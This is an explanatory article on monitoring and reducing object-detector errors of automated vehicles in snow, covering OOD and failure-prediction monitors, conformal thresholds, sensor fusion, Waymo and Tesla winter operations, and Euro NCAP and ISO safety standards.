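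One test of these monitors used the snowy images in ACDC, the Swiss driving dataset. With the limit set to accept 95% of clear images, the best monitor wrongly accepted only 3% of the snowy ones. It used features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. The choice of network made a large difference. With the two best versions of each network, the monitors wrongly accepted 3–5% of snowy images using CLIP, 4–24% using Grounding DINO, 34–48% using DINO and 28–62% using DINOv2.

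But a monitor can recognise snow without recognising the detector's errors. The cars in ACDC's snowy images may carry little snow, and the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy on them. A monitor that flags 97% of these images may therefore flag many scenes where the detector finds cars about as well as usual. On a day of steady snow it would flag nearly every frame, so the warning would not show whether the detector had missed a third of the parked cars on a street or found them all.

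Keser and colleagues checked whether flagged images contain more errors, but used Indian street scenes rather than snow. Their test network was trained on German streets and assigns a class to every pixel. Its accuracy, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true areas, was 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Unfamiliar images were harder on average, but a system would have to discard three quarters of the images to gain about six percentage points.

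There is even less evidence for lidar, and there seems to be no published test of an OOD monitor on snowy scans. Yang and Bos found that the amount of snowfall had almost no value of its own for predicting whether a detector would find a car. A lidar monitor that mainly responds to snowfall might therefore predict misses poorly, at least in conditions like those they studied.

### Predicting misses directly

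Another approach is to train a monitor on the detector's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8's detection of people. They ran the detector on labelled photographs from COCO and marked each photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. Their monitor, KGFP, compares the detector's features with those of DINO, an image model trained without labels. Training pushes the two sets of features together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones, so a large difference between them is a warning.

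The researchers set each monitor's limit so that it flagged 5% of safe images in COCO, then applied the same limit to other images, including a set with rain, snow and fog. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | COCO | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None (all images accepted) | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% |
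| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| GRAM (correlations between features) | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 71.4% |

On COCO, the OOD scores barely helped, because most misses there occur in ordinary images. KGFP reduced the share of people missed in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather the reduction was much smaller, from 33.9% to 28.6%, but still larger than with the OOD scores.

Some of the gain on COCO may come from rejecting crowded pictures, because one missed person makes an image unsafe and a miss is more likely in a crowd. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report separate results for snow or the share of bad-weather images that KGFP rejected. That share matters because a monitor can score well by accepting only a few easy images, yet be of little use on the road. KGFP must also run a second large network, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay.

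Yatbaz and colleagues built a much lighter monitor for lidar. It reduces the detector's internal features to a few statistics for each scan, such as the average, the spread and the maximum, and a small network analyses these statistics across four successive scans. A scan counts as a failure if the detector misses a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Using four scans instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6 to 70.4.

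That is a small gain on a hard task. The test used nuScenes, which has no snow sequences, so it does not show whether the monitor would work in winter. Snow could change the feature statistics in every scan, including those where the detector misses nothing, and an alarm threshold set in clear weather might then produce many more false alarms.

### Anomaly maps of the road

Anomaly segmentation scores how unusual each pixel looks, so it can mark an object that has no bounding box. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test in real snow. The method covers one patch of road at a time and uses a network to repaint it from its surroundings. If the patch contained an obstacle, the repainted version shows plain road. A second network compares the original with the repainted version and marks the differences, ignoring small ones such as changes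 in road texture.

They compared this method with eight others on 105 daylight frames and 55 frames taken during a snowfall. The table gives average precision for obstacle pixels. The last column is the share of normal road pixels that each method wrongly flags in the snowfall frames when its limit is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

| Method | AP, daylight | AP, snowfall | Road wrongly flagged, snowfall |
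|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing and repainting | 84.7 | 55.3 | 10.8% |
| Training with pasted-in outliers | 70.8 | 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Rebuilding the scene from predicted classes | 34.5 | 19.2 | 15.0% |
| Uncertainty between classes | 26.2 | 2.9 | 60.9% |
| Bayesian network | 13.0 | 0.8 | 51.6% |
| Dirichlet network | 11.7 | 0.6 | 45.5% |
| Extra class for unknown things | 8.7 | 2.9 | 22.6% |
| Density of features, several layers | 2.3 | 0.9 | 38.6% |
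| Density of features, one layer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.1% |

Seven of the eight other methods had an AP below 3 in snow. Obstacles typically cover less than 2% of the road, and random guessing would give an AP about equal to that share, so these methods were little or no better than guessing. The one that did best in daylight, which learned from pasted-in outliers, fell from 70.8 to 0.7 in snow. Lis and colleagues explain that flakes in the air can trigger false alarms and that a water drop on the lens can hide part of the view.

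Even the paper's own method wrongly flagged about a tenth of the road in snow at the 95% setting, compared with 2.3% in daylight. Blurring the training images and adding noise to them helped the method on rough roads in daylight but made it worse in snow. The 55 frames come from a single sequence, so another snowfall could give quite different scores. The obstacles were unusual objects lying on the road, and none was a snow-covered car.

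Anomaly segmentation has improved greatly since then. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a method that catches 95% of obstacle pixels on a standard road-obstacle benchmark while wrongly flagging only 0.06% of normal pixels. However, *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this benchmark covers clear, frosty and night scenes, and that most others contain only clear weather.

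Xia and colleagues collected 468 images of unusual objects from the internet, 218 of them in bad weather that included snow and blizzards. They found that leading methods did substantially worse on these images than on existing benchmarks and that bad weather easily led to false alarms. The objects and landscapes in the collection are more varied than those in the benchmarks, so weather may account for only part of the drop.

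*ClimaOoD* (2025) found smaller drops in performance with computer-generated weather. All four methods tested did worse in bad conditions, but the AUROC of one of the strongest fell only from 98.1 to 97.8 on city streets. The largest drops were in tunnels and at night. Generated weather may be easier to handle than a real snowstorm because it lacks problems such as water on the lens unless someone adds them.

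A method scores well on these benchmarks mostly by finding objects from new classes, and a snow-covered car does not belong to one. Xia and colleagues, for example, label an object as an anomaly only if it is outside the 19 standard street classes. A method that flagged a snow-covered car would lose points, even if the detector had missed the car.

A pixel-level monitor can also check known classes. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used the Mahalanobis distance to reject pixels with unusual class scores. This greatly reduced errors among the remaining pixels but left gaps in the image. They tested the method on four driving datasets but did not test it separately on snow. If a network confidently labels a white car as part of a snowbank, the car's pixels may also pass this check.

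### Disagreement between sensors or frames

A monitor can also compare two views of the same scene. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) lists several such comparisons, including those between successive frames, the two images of a stereo camera, and different types of sensor. If the lidar detector reports a car where the camera detector reports nothing, at least one of them is wrong.

Comparing camera and lidar detections looks promising for catching errors caused by accumulated snow, because the snow affects the two sensors differently. It hides the windows and lights that a camera detector may rely on, but it can add lidar points to the car. Suppose the camera detector misses 30 of 100 snow-covered cars and the lidar detector misses 10. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss about three cars, and the comparison catches the camera's other 27 misses. If all 10 cars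 that lidar misses are also missed by the camera, the comparison catches only 20.

The second case may be more realistic for distant or partly hidden cars, which are hard for both sensors to detect. Falling snow would also add disagreements, since flakes can create stray lidar points with no matching camera detection. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that adding sensors just for monitoring is not always worth the cost, although many automated vehicles already have both cameras and lidar.

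Comparing successive frames works best for brief errors and worst for those that last longest. If a detector reports a pedestrian in nine frames out of ten, software can easily spot the gap. But a parked car under thick snow may be missing from every frame, which leaves no inconsistency to detect. Ice on the windscreen can likewise produce the same false detection in every frame.

### Useful and needless alarms

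Most boxes are correct, so even a good monitor can produce far more needless alarms than useful ones. Suppose that a detector reports 10,000 boxes, of which 100 are wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong boxes and 5% of the correct ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct boxes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, flag an actual error. For half of the alarms to be useful, the monitor could flag no more than 0.8% of the correct boxes. At ten boxes per frame and ten frames per second, the 10,000 boxes cover 100 seconds of driving, so the monitor would raise about five false alarms per second. Software could merge many of these because they would concern the same object in successive frames. The table excludes cars for which the detector drew no box.

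Snow can make the alarms less informative even though it causes more errors. Suppose the number of wrong boxes rises to 300 out of 10,000, and the monitor, whose alarm threshold was set on summer images, flags 40% of the correct boxes because they look unfamiliar. If it still catches 80% of the errors, it raises 240 correct alarms and 3,880 false ones, so fewer than 6% of its alarms point to an error.

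Yatbaz and colleagues' results show the same problem with real data. The detector missed at least one object in 918 of the 6,019 scans. With the limit set to catch 80% of these scans, the monitor also flagged 50.2% of the scans without a miss. That is about 734 useful alarms and 2,561 false ones. About 22% of the alarms were useful, compared with 15% for scans picked at random. A stricter limit that caught only half of the scans with a miss would raise the useful share to about 27%.

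Zimmermann and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because too many warnings are false. Software doesn't have this problem, but a vehicle that slowed down for every alarm would brake needlessly for much of the winter. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on how the vehicle responds, since a needless emergency stop is much worse than a slightly larger gap to the car ahead.

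## What reduces these errors, and what should a vehicle do when warned?

Slowing down is probably the most useful response to an uncertain warning, because it limits the harm from both missed and invented objects. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some missed objects but creates more false ones. Winter training images and extra sensors can reduce the errors, though hardly anyone has measured their effect on snow-covered cars. Waymo and Tesla do not appear to publish error rates for snow.

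### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

A car that slows down needs less road to stop, and its detector gets more frames of each object before the car reaches it. For a speed v, a delay t before braking and a deceleration a:

- stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose the delay before braking is half a second, and the tyres can slow the vehicle by 7 m/s² on dry asphalt but only 2.5 m/s² on packed snow. From 50 km/h, the vehicle stops in about 21 metres on asphalt and 46 metres on snow. If the detector first reports a snow-covered car 25 metres away, the vehicle can stop in time on asphalt but not on snow. From 30 km/h, it needs only about 18 metres on snow.

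A lower speed also makes phantoms less dangerous. The software has time to wait for a few more frames before it brakes hard, and a needless stop is less of a shock to the driver behind.

Waymo says its system responds similarly to slippery roads, adjusting speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. But grip is only a rough guide to how well an object detector works, because a ploughed and salted street can offer good traction while the cars parked along it are still buried in snow.

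In a car with a driver, the system can also hand back control. The driver needs time to look up and understand the scene, so a handover works better for a gradual change, such as thickening snowfall, than for a single doubtful object 30 metres ahead. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so its last resort is to stop.

Stopping can itself create a hazard. During heavy rain in San Francisco in November 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped in the middle of a flooded crossing and other cars had to drive around it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo took its taxis off the road before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A company can do the same before a blizzard so that stopped cars don't block snowploughs.

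### The operational design domain

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In the EU, this domain is part of a vehicle's type approval, as TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* explains. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a system that reaches the edge of its domain to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe state.

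Colorado leaves more to the company. Denver officials told councillors that Waymo had certified its technology as safe by ticking a box, without input from any public official, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*.

A weather limit works only if the vehicle can tell when it has reached that limit. Forecasts and rain sensors can identify falling snow, but they provide little information about snow on parked cars. A domain defined by snowfall or visibility would allow driving on a sunny morning after a storm, when parked cars may carry the most snow. An OOD monitor could help because it responds to how the scene looks.

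One flagged frame is too little evidence for a stop. At ten frames per second, a monitor that flags 5% of familiar images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average in clear weather. Software could wait until the monitor has flagged most frames over about half a minute. That delay would be acceptable for snow cover, which usually extends along a whole street, but not for a pedestrian about to cross.

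A detector can work well in an unfamiliar scene, so a fleet should not treat every warning as a sign that a vehicle has reached the limit of the conditions it is designed to drive in. Developers could instead set that limit from measured errors, by labeling images at several levels of snow cover, measuring the miss rate at each level, and excluding the levels where it is too high. When warned, the vehicle would slow down and estimate the snow cover, and it would leave the road only if that level was excluded.

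### A threshold for each kind of weather

Lowering the confidence threshold needs no retraining, but a developer has to decide how far to lower it. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested a method that derives the threshold from a limit on missed objects. They applied it to YOLOv8x, a large YOLO model trained on COCO. Their bad-weather images came from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs. They list 889 usable images from it: 256 in fog, 243 in blowing sand, 203 in snow and 187 in rain. They also used BDD100K images sorted by weather and time of day.

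The method, called conformal risk control, sets a separate threshold for each condition. For snow, it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a budget α, the largest acceptable average share of missed objects per image. Taylor and colleagues chose 20%.
2. The detector processes n labelled snow images. For a threshold τ, the loss of an image is the share of its objects that have no matching box with a score of at least τ.
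3. R(τ) is the average loss over the n images.
4. The developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies this condition:

- (n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 represents an imaginary extra image in which the detector misses everything. It matters most when there are few images. The average loss can be at most 19.2% with 100 snow images and 12% with ten. With four, the detector must not miss any objects.

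The guarantee covers the next, unlabelled snowy image. It requires that this image and the n labelled ones be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source in random order. The new image is then as likely to be difficult as any of the others, so its expected loss equals the average over all n + 1 images. Because the developer assumed the worst possible loss for the new image, the chosen threshold is no higher than the one that would meet the budget if all n + 1 losses were known. Lowering a threshold never adds a miss, so the expected loss stays within α.

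Lowering the threshold tends to add phantoms, so the same argument does not limit them. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), which introduced the detection method that Taylor and colleagues adapted, shows a photograph in which the detector labels the moon as a kite. The guarantee still holds for that photograph because false boxes do not count against it.

### What the thresholds gained and cost

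With a separate threshold for each of the four DAWN weather conditions, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in every condition, on images not used to set the thresholds. It produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog, about six percentage points more. Taylor and colleagues name only fog as a failure of the shared threshold, which suggests that a separate threshold matters less for snow.

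Limiting misses caused many more false alarms at night. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects in BDD100K's night images. Separate thresholds brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No planner could brake for all of these, so a later step would have to remove most of them, perhaps by checking whether a box persists over several frames or whether lidar also detects the object.

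A stricter limit on missed objects may be impossible to meet. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001, so no threshold could guarantee a miss rate of, say, 5%. The limit also applies only to the average miss rate. A detector that finds every car in four pictures but none in a fifth picture, where snow has buried them all, has an average miss rate of 20%.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the right weather condition. Taylor and colleagues did not test a wrong choice directly, but the night results show what can happen when a vehicle applies a clear-day threshold in harder conditions. When they tried to identify the weather from camera images alone, they could not distinguish fog from the other conditions.

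Even occasional mistakes in judging the weather can push the miss rate over a tight limit. Suppose a detector misses 19% of objects in snow with the snow threshold and 30% with the clear-weather threshold. If the vehicle mistakes one snowy image in ten for clear weather, it misses 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 30%, or 20.1%, of objects in snow. Using the snow threshold on a clear day mostly adds phantom objects.

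Snow can also vary too much for one label. Photographs of traffic in light snowfall and of a street of buried cars both count as "snow", but a threshold set on the first is not guaranteed to work on the second. There is also no guarantee for a vehicle that spends an hour in the same storm, because its images are not a random sample from a mixed collection.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

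Taylor and colleagues also propose a rule that starts from the relative cost of the two errors. The developer chooses a number λ, which is how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of containing a real object, keeping it causes 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it has an average cost of λ × p. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when:

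- p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the vehicle keeps only boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. With λ = 10, the threshold falls to 9.1%, so the vehicle keeps a box for a snow-covered car with a probability of 20%. A vehicle could use a high λ on a quiet street and a lower one on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. Taylor and colleagues estimate them with a set of decision trees that use 68 properties of each box, including its score, size, position and overlap with other boxes. They fitted the trees on 21,831 BDD100K images, and the estimates were very accurate on other images from BDD100K. But in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% limit contained real objects, so the rule would discard some boxes it should keep. The paper doesn't give this figure for snow.

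By this measure of cost, separate thresholds for each kind of weather were no better than a single threshold, with a total cost 0.98 to 1.03 times as high. They keep misses within a set limit in each condition, but recovering the missed objects also produces more false alarms.

### Real and generated winter images

Training on winter images can raise a detector's scores for real objects, which is an alternative to accepting lower-scoring detections. This training added 5 to 12 points of AP on the snowy photographs of Ding and colleagues, and about 3 points for a lidar detector on the Canadian scans. These gains do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer misses and how much from fewer phantoms.

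Some of the benefit may also come from variety in the training images rather than from snow itself. In tests by Shapiro and colleagues, training on snow or rain images improved performance in fog more than training on fog images did.

Generated images could supply the snow-covered cars that real datasets lack, but the simplest methods do not put snow where it would lie. Shapiro and colleagues describe one that overexposes bright areas to imitate snow deposits, adds flakes, removes 70% of the colour and shifts the picture towards blue. Because it picks out areas by brightness, it whitens a pale wall as readily as a car roof. They also produced images with a more advanced generator. Of these, the night and rain images helped most, and combining three generated conditions did not give the best results.

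A simulator can place snow more realistically because it stores the shape of every surface. *SnowyLane* uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to build German country roads with three levels of snow cover. At the lowest level the lane markings are visible, at the middle level traffic has left tracks, and at the highest level snow covers all the asphalt. The program can also add the banks that snowploughs leave along the road.

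The dataset is for training lane detection, not object detection, but the approach could address both kinds of error. Unlabelled snowbanks would teach a detector to treat them as background. Adding snow to the roofs and bonnets of simulated cars, while keeping their boxes labelled "car", would teach it to recognise partly covered cars. Training on both would be safer than training on snowbanks alone.

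There is no direct evidence for either step. The traffic-sign experiment by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues comes closest, but signs have flat faces, unlike cars. No published study appears to test whether generated coats, hoods and scarves improve pedestrian detection. An image generator could dress the people in existing street photographs, but it might also change their pose or leave traces that the detector learns to recognise.

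### Combining sensors

A second sensor can reduce either misses or phantoms, depending on how the software combines the reports. In the earlier example with independent misses, the camera detector missed 30 of 100 snow-covered cars and the lidar detector missed 10. If the vehicle accepts any object that either detector reports, it misses 3 cars but accepts the phantoms from both. If it accepts only objects that both report, it misses 37 cars but removes nearly every phantom that appears in one sensor alone.

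Real systems usually work between these extremes. They combine scores or internal features, so that a strong lidar detection can make up for a weak camera one. If the camera image is flagged, the software could give more weight to lidar. This is sensible when snow is lying on cars, which may even add lidar points, but not in a heavy snowstorm, when lidar also loses distant objects.

Radar helps because radio waves pass through falling snow far better than light does, and a car's metal body reflects them strongly. However, its resolution is coarse, so a parked car can be hard to distinguish from a barrier or a manhole cover. Pedestrians also reflect radar much more weakly than cars do. In the test of three SUVs, at least one with radar still failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

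Thermal cameras mainly help with detecting pedestrians. A pedestrian's face stays warmer than a freezing street, whereas a car parked overnight is about as cold as the snow on it. A heap of snow is also cold, so a thermal camera could help to reject a heap mistaken for a pedestrian, but not one mistaken for a parked car.

No published test appears to report how many snow-covered cars these sensors miss when used together, so the table's comparison of the remedies is based partly on reasoning.

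| Remedy | Misses | Phantoms | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | fewer | more | Misses in fog fell from 25% to 19% |
| Training on snowy scans | fewer, probably | unclear | Lidar AP in snow rose from 64.2 to 67.4 |
| Training on look-alikes as background | slightly more, possibly | fewer | YOLOv10's phantoms fell from 701 to 133, in pictures not chosen for snow |
| Training on generated snow | fewer, probably | unclear | Accuracy on snowy traffic signs rose to about 76% |
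| Heating and cleaning the sensors | fewer | fewer, if ice on the glass causes them | None |
| Accepting reports from either sensor | fewer | more | None for snow-covered cars |
| Requiring two sensors to agree | more | fewer | None for snow-covered cars |

### Waymo's winter method

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together. It designed its newest taxi, the Ojai, partly for snowy conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026) lists 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars on the vehicle.

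In October 2025, Waymo set out a four-step method for winter. First, Waymo defines the conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout. Second, it develops hardware and software for them. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and each car shares what it learns about conditions with the rest of the fleet in that city. Third, it validates the system on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Fourth, it expands its service, with rules about when the cars may operate in local conditions.

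By then, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles it reports in total. That much snow driving is enough to collect many images of snow-covered cars, but rare events, such as a phantom pedestrian that causes hard braking, might appear only a few times.

In July 2025, a Waymo representative said the company had not yet validated driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). Waymo then spent the winter testing in several northern cities. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes footage from six locations, including Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. Waymo told Hunt that its cars can already identify and drive around snowbanks, and that it was working on better places to drop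 off passengers when snow is piled at the kerb.

Denver offered little practice in snow, because the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, according to Metzger. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) quotes Waymo's response that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. This is plausible for the appearance of snow on cars, which differs little between Denver and Minneapolis.

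Waymo opened its Denver service to selected riders on 1 September 2026 (Prentzel, 2026). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. TNW notes that Waymo did not say at the launch whether the taxis would drive in snow. In October, Waymo began testing without a driver in Detroit, at first offering rides only to its employees, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026).

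There has been no public test yet this winter. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow, even though its Denver service was open. By 4 December, Waymo had more than 100 driverless taxis in the city, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). The incidents described in that article, at a farmers market and a construction zone, happened in September. Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, answered only "we'll see" when asked in KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) whether the cars are safer in bad weather there.

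### Tesla's cameras

Tesla relies on cameras alone. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*), and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand". If snow hides the features its detector uses, such a car has no other kind of sensor to reveal the mistake. It can still compare successive frames and the views of neighbouring cameras, but these may all show the same white shape.

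Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes a post in which Musk attributes the limited night hours of Tesla's Austin robotaxi service to the difficulty of seeing grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark. A white car in front of a snowbank also contrasts little with its background, though it is much larger and usually better lit.

Tesla may have an advantage in training data because its customers already drive through snow in places such as Norway and Canada. If the company collects enough images from those drives, its detectors could be trained on far more snow-covered cars than the detectors in published experiments, most of which were trained on few or no images of snow. But more data would not restore details that the snow hides.

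A dirty lens is a bigger problem without a driver to notice it. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026) reports that observers saw washers on the side cameras of Tesla's Austin robotaxis in January. A Tesla vice president also suggested using lasers to clear the glass in front of a camera, but gave no date. Such devices could prevent phantom detections caused by ice on the glass, but would not help with snow on other vehicles.

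WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis, which have operated mainly in warm places, appeared in Detroit alongside Waymo's in November 2026. This winter will therefore test both approaches on the same streets. A fair comparison would need the number of crashes, the distance each fleet drives in snow, and whether a person supervises the cars.

### What the companies do not publish

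Neither company appears to have published how often its detectors miss snow-covered cars or people in heavy clothing, how often they report phantom objects in snow, or how much snowfall or snow cover makes its vehicles stop driving. Crash statistics cannot replace the missing error rates, because a missed parked car causes no crash if it is outside the vehicle's path, and a phantom object may cause only a brief slowdown.

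Local authorities may not be able to demand the data. Officials explained in the Denver7 report that Denver cannot require Waymo to share any, because state law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles.

On 3 December 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission extended public disclosure of operational design domains to two more of its robotaxi programmes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Tesla and Waymo had opposed new disclosure by the commission, arguing that the state's motor vehicle department already handles the matter. The rule covers only a few general details, which might show whether a company allows its cars to drive in snow, but not how well the detectors work there.

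### Safety standards and crash tests

A car can miss a snow-covered vehicle even when its camera, computer and software all work as designed. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the design cannot handle a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way.

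Under ISO 21448, developers should look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, such as snow on a parked car. The standard groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, such as a particular shape of snow that a detector mistakes for a person. The standard describes a process and sets no maximum miss rate for snow, so two companies could follow it and accept very different risks.

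Euro NCAP's 2026 tests are more specific, but they do not include snow. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track, no rain or snowfall, visibility of more than one kilometre and a temperature between 5 and 40 °C. The surroundings must be plain, without vehicle-like silhouettes that could disturb the sensors. These rules make the tests repeatable, but they exclude snow-covered backgrounds and shapes that might cause phantom detections.

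The 2026 programme does give some credit for coping with variation. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that about 10% of the points for frontal collisions and lane departures depend on "robustness layers", which are changes to the standard scenarios. One layer covers rain, fog, dirt, ice and moisture, and another covers the target's appearance, including its colour, accessories and shape. Winter clothing would fit under appearance, but the weather layer does not explicitly include snow.

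Manufacturers support their claims about weather and appearance with their own data from real driving, and Euro NCAP does not routinely check those claims on a track. The function must remain available in bad weather, although it may lose some performance. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists speed, starting position, roadside clutter, blocked views and glare among the variations that laboratories check. A car could therefore earn a good rating without an independent test of whether it brakes for a person in a padded coat.

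In research tests of four cars, Euro NCAP dressed the pedestrian dummy in a high-visibility jacket and in dark clothing. Palao and colleagues found that some changes to the scene sharply reduced certain cars' braking performance, but their examples (parked vehicles, traffic cones and partly hidden pedestrians) don't include clothing. From 2029, Euro NCAP aims to test wider ranges of conditions and add variations in weather and light, probably with more simulation.
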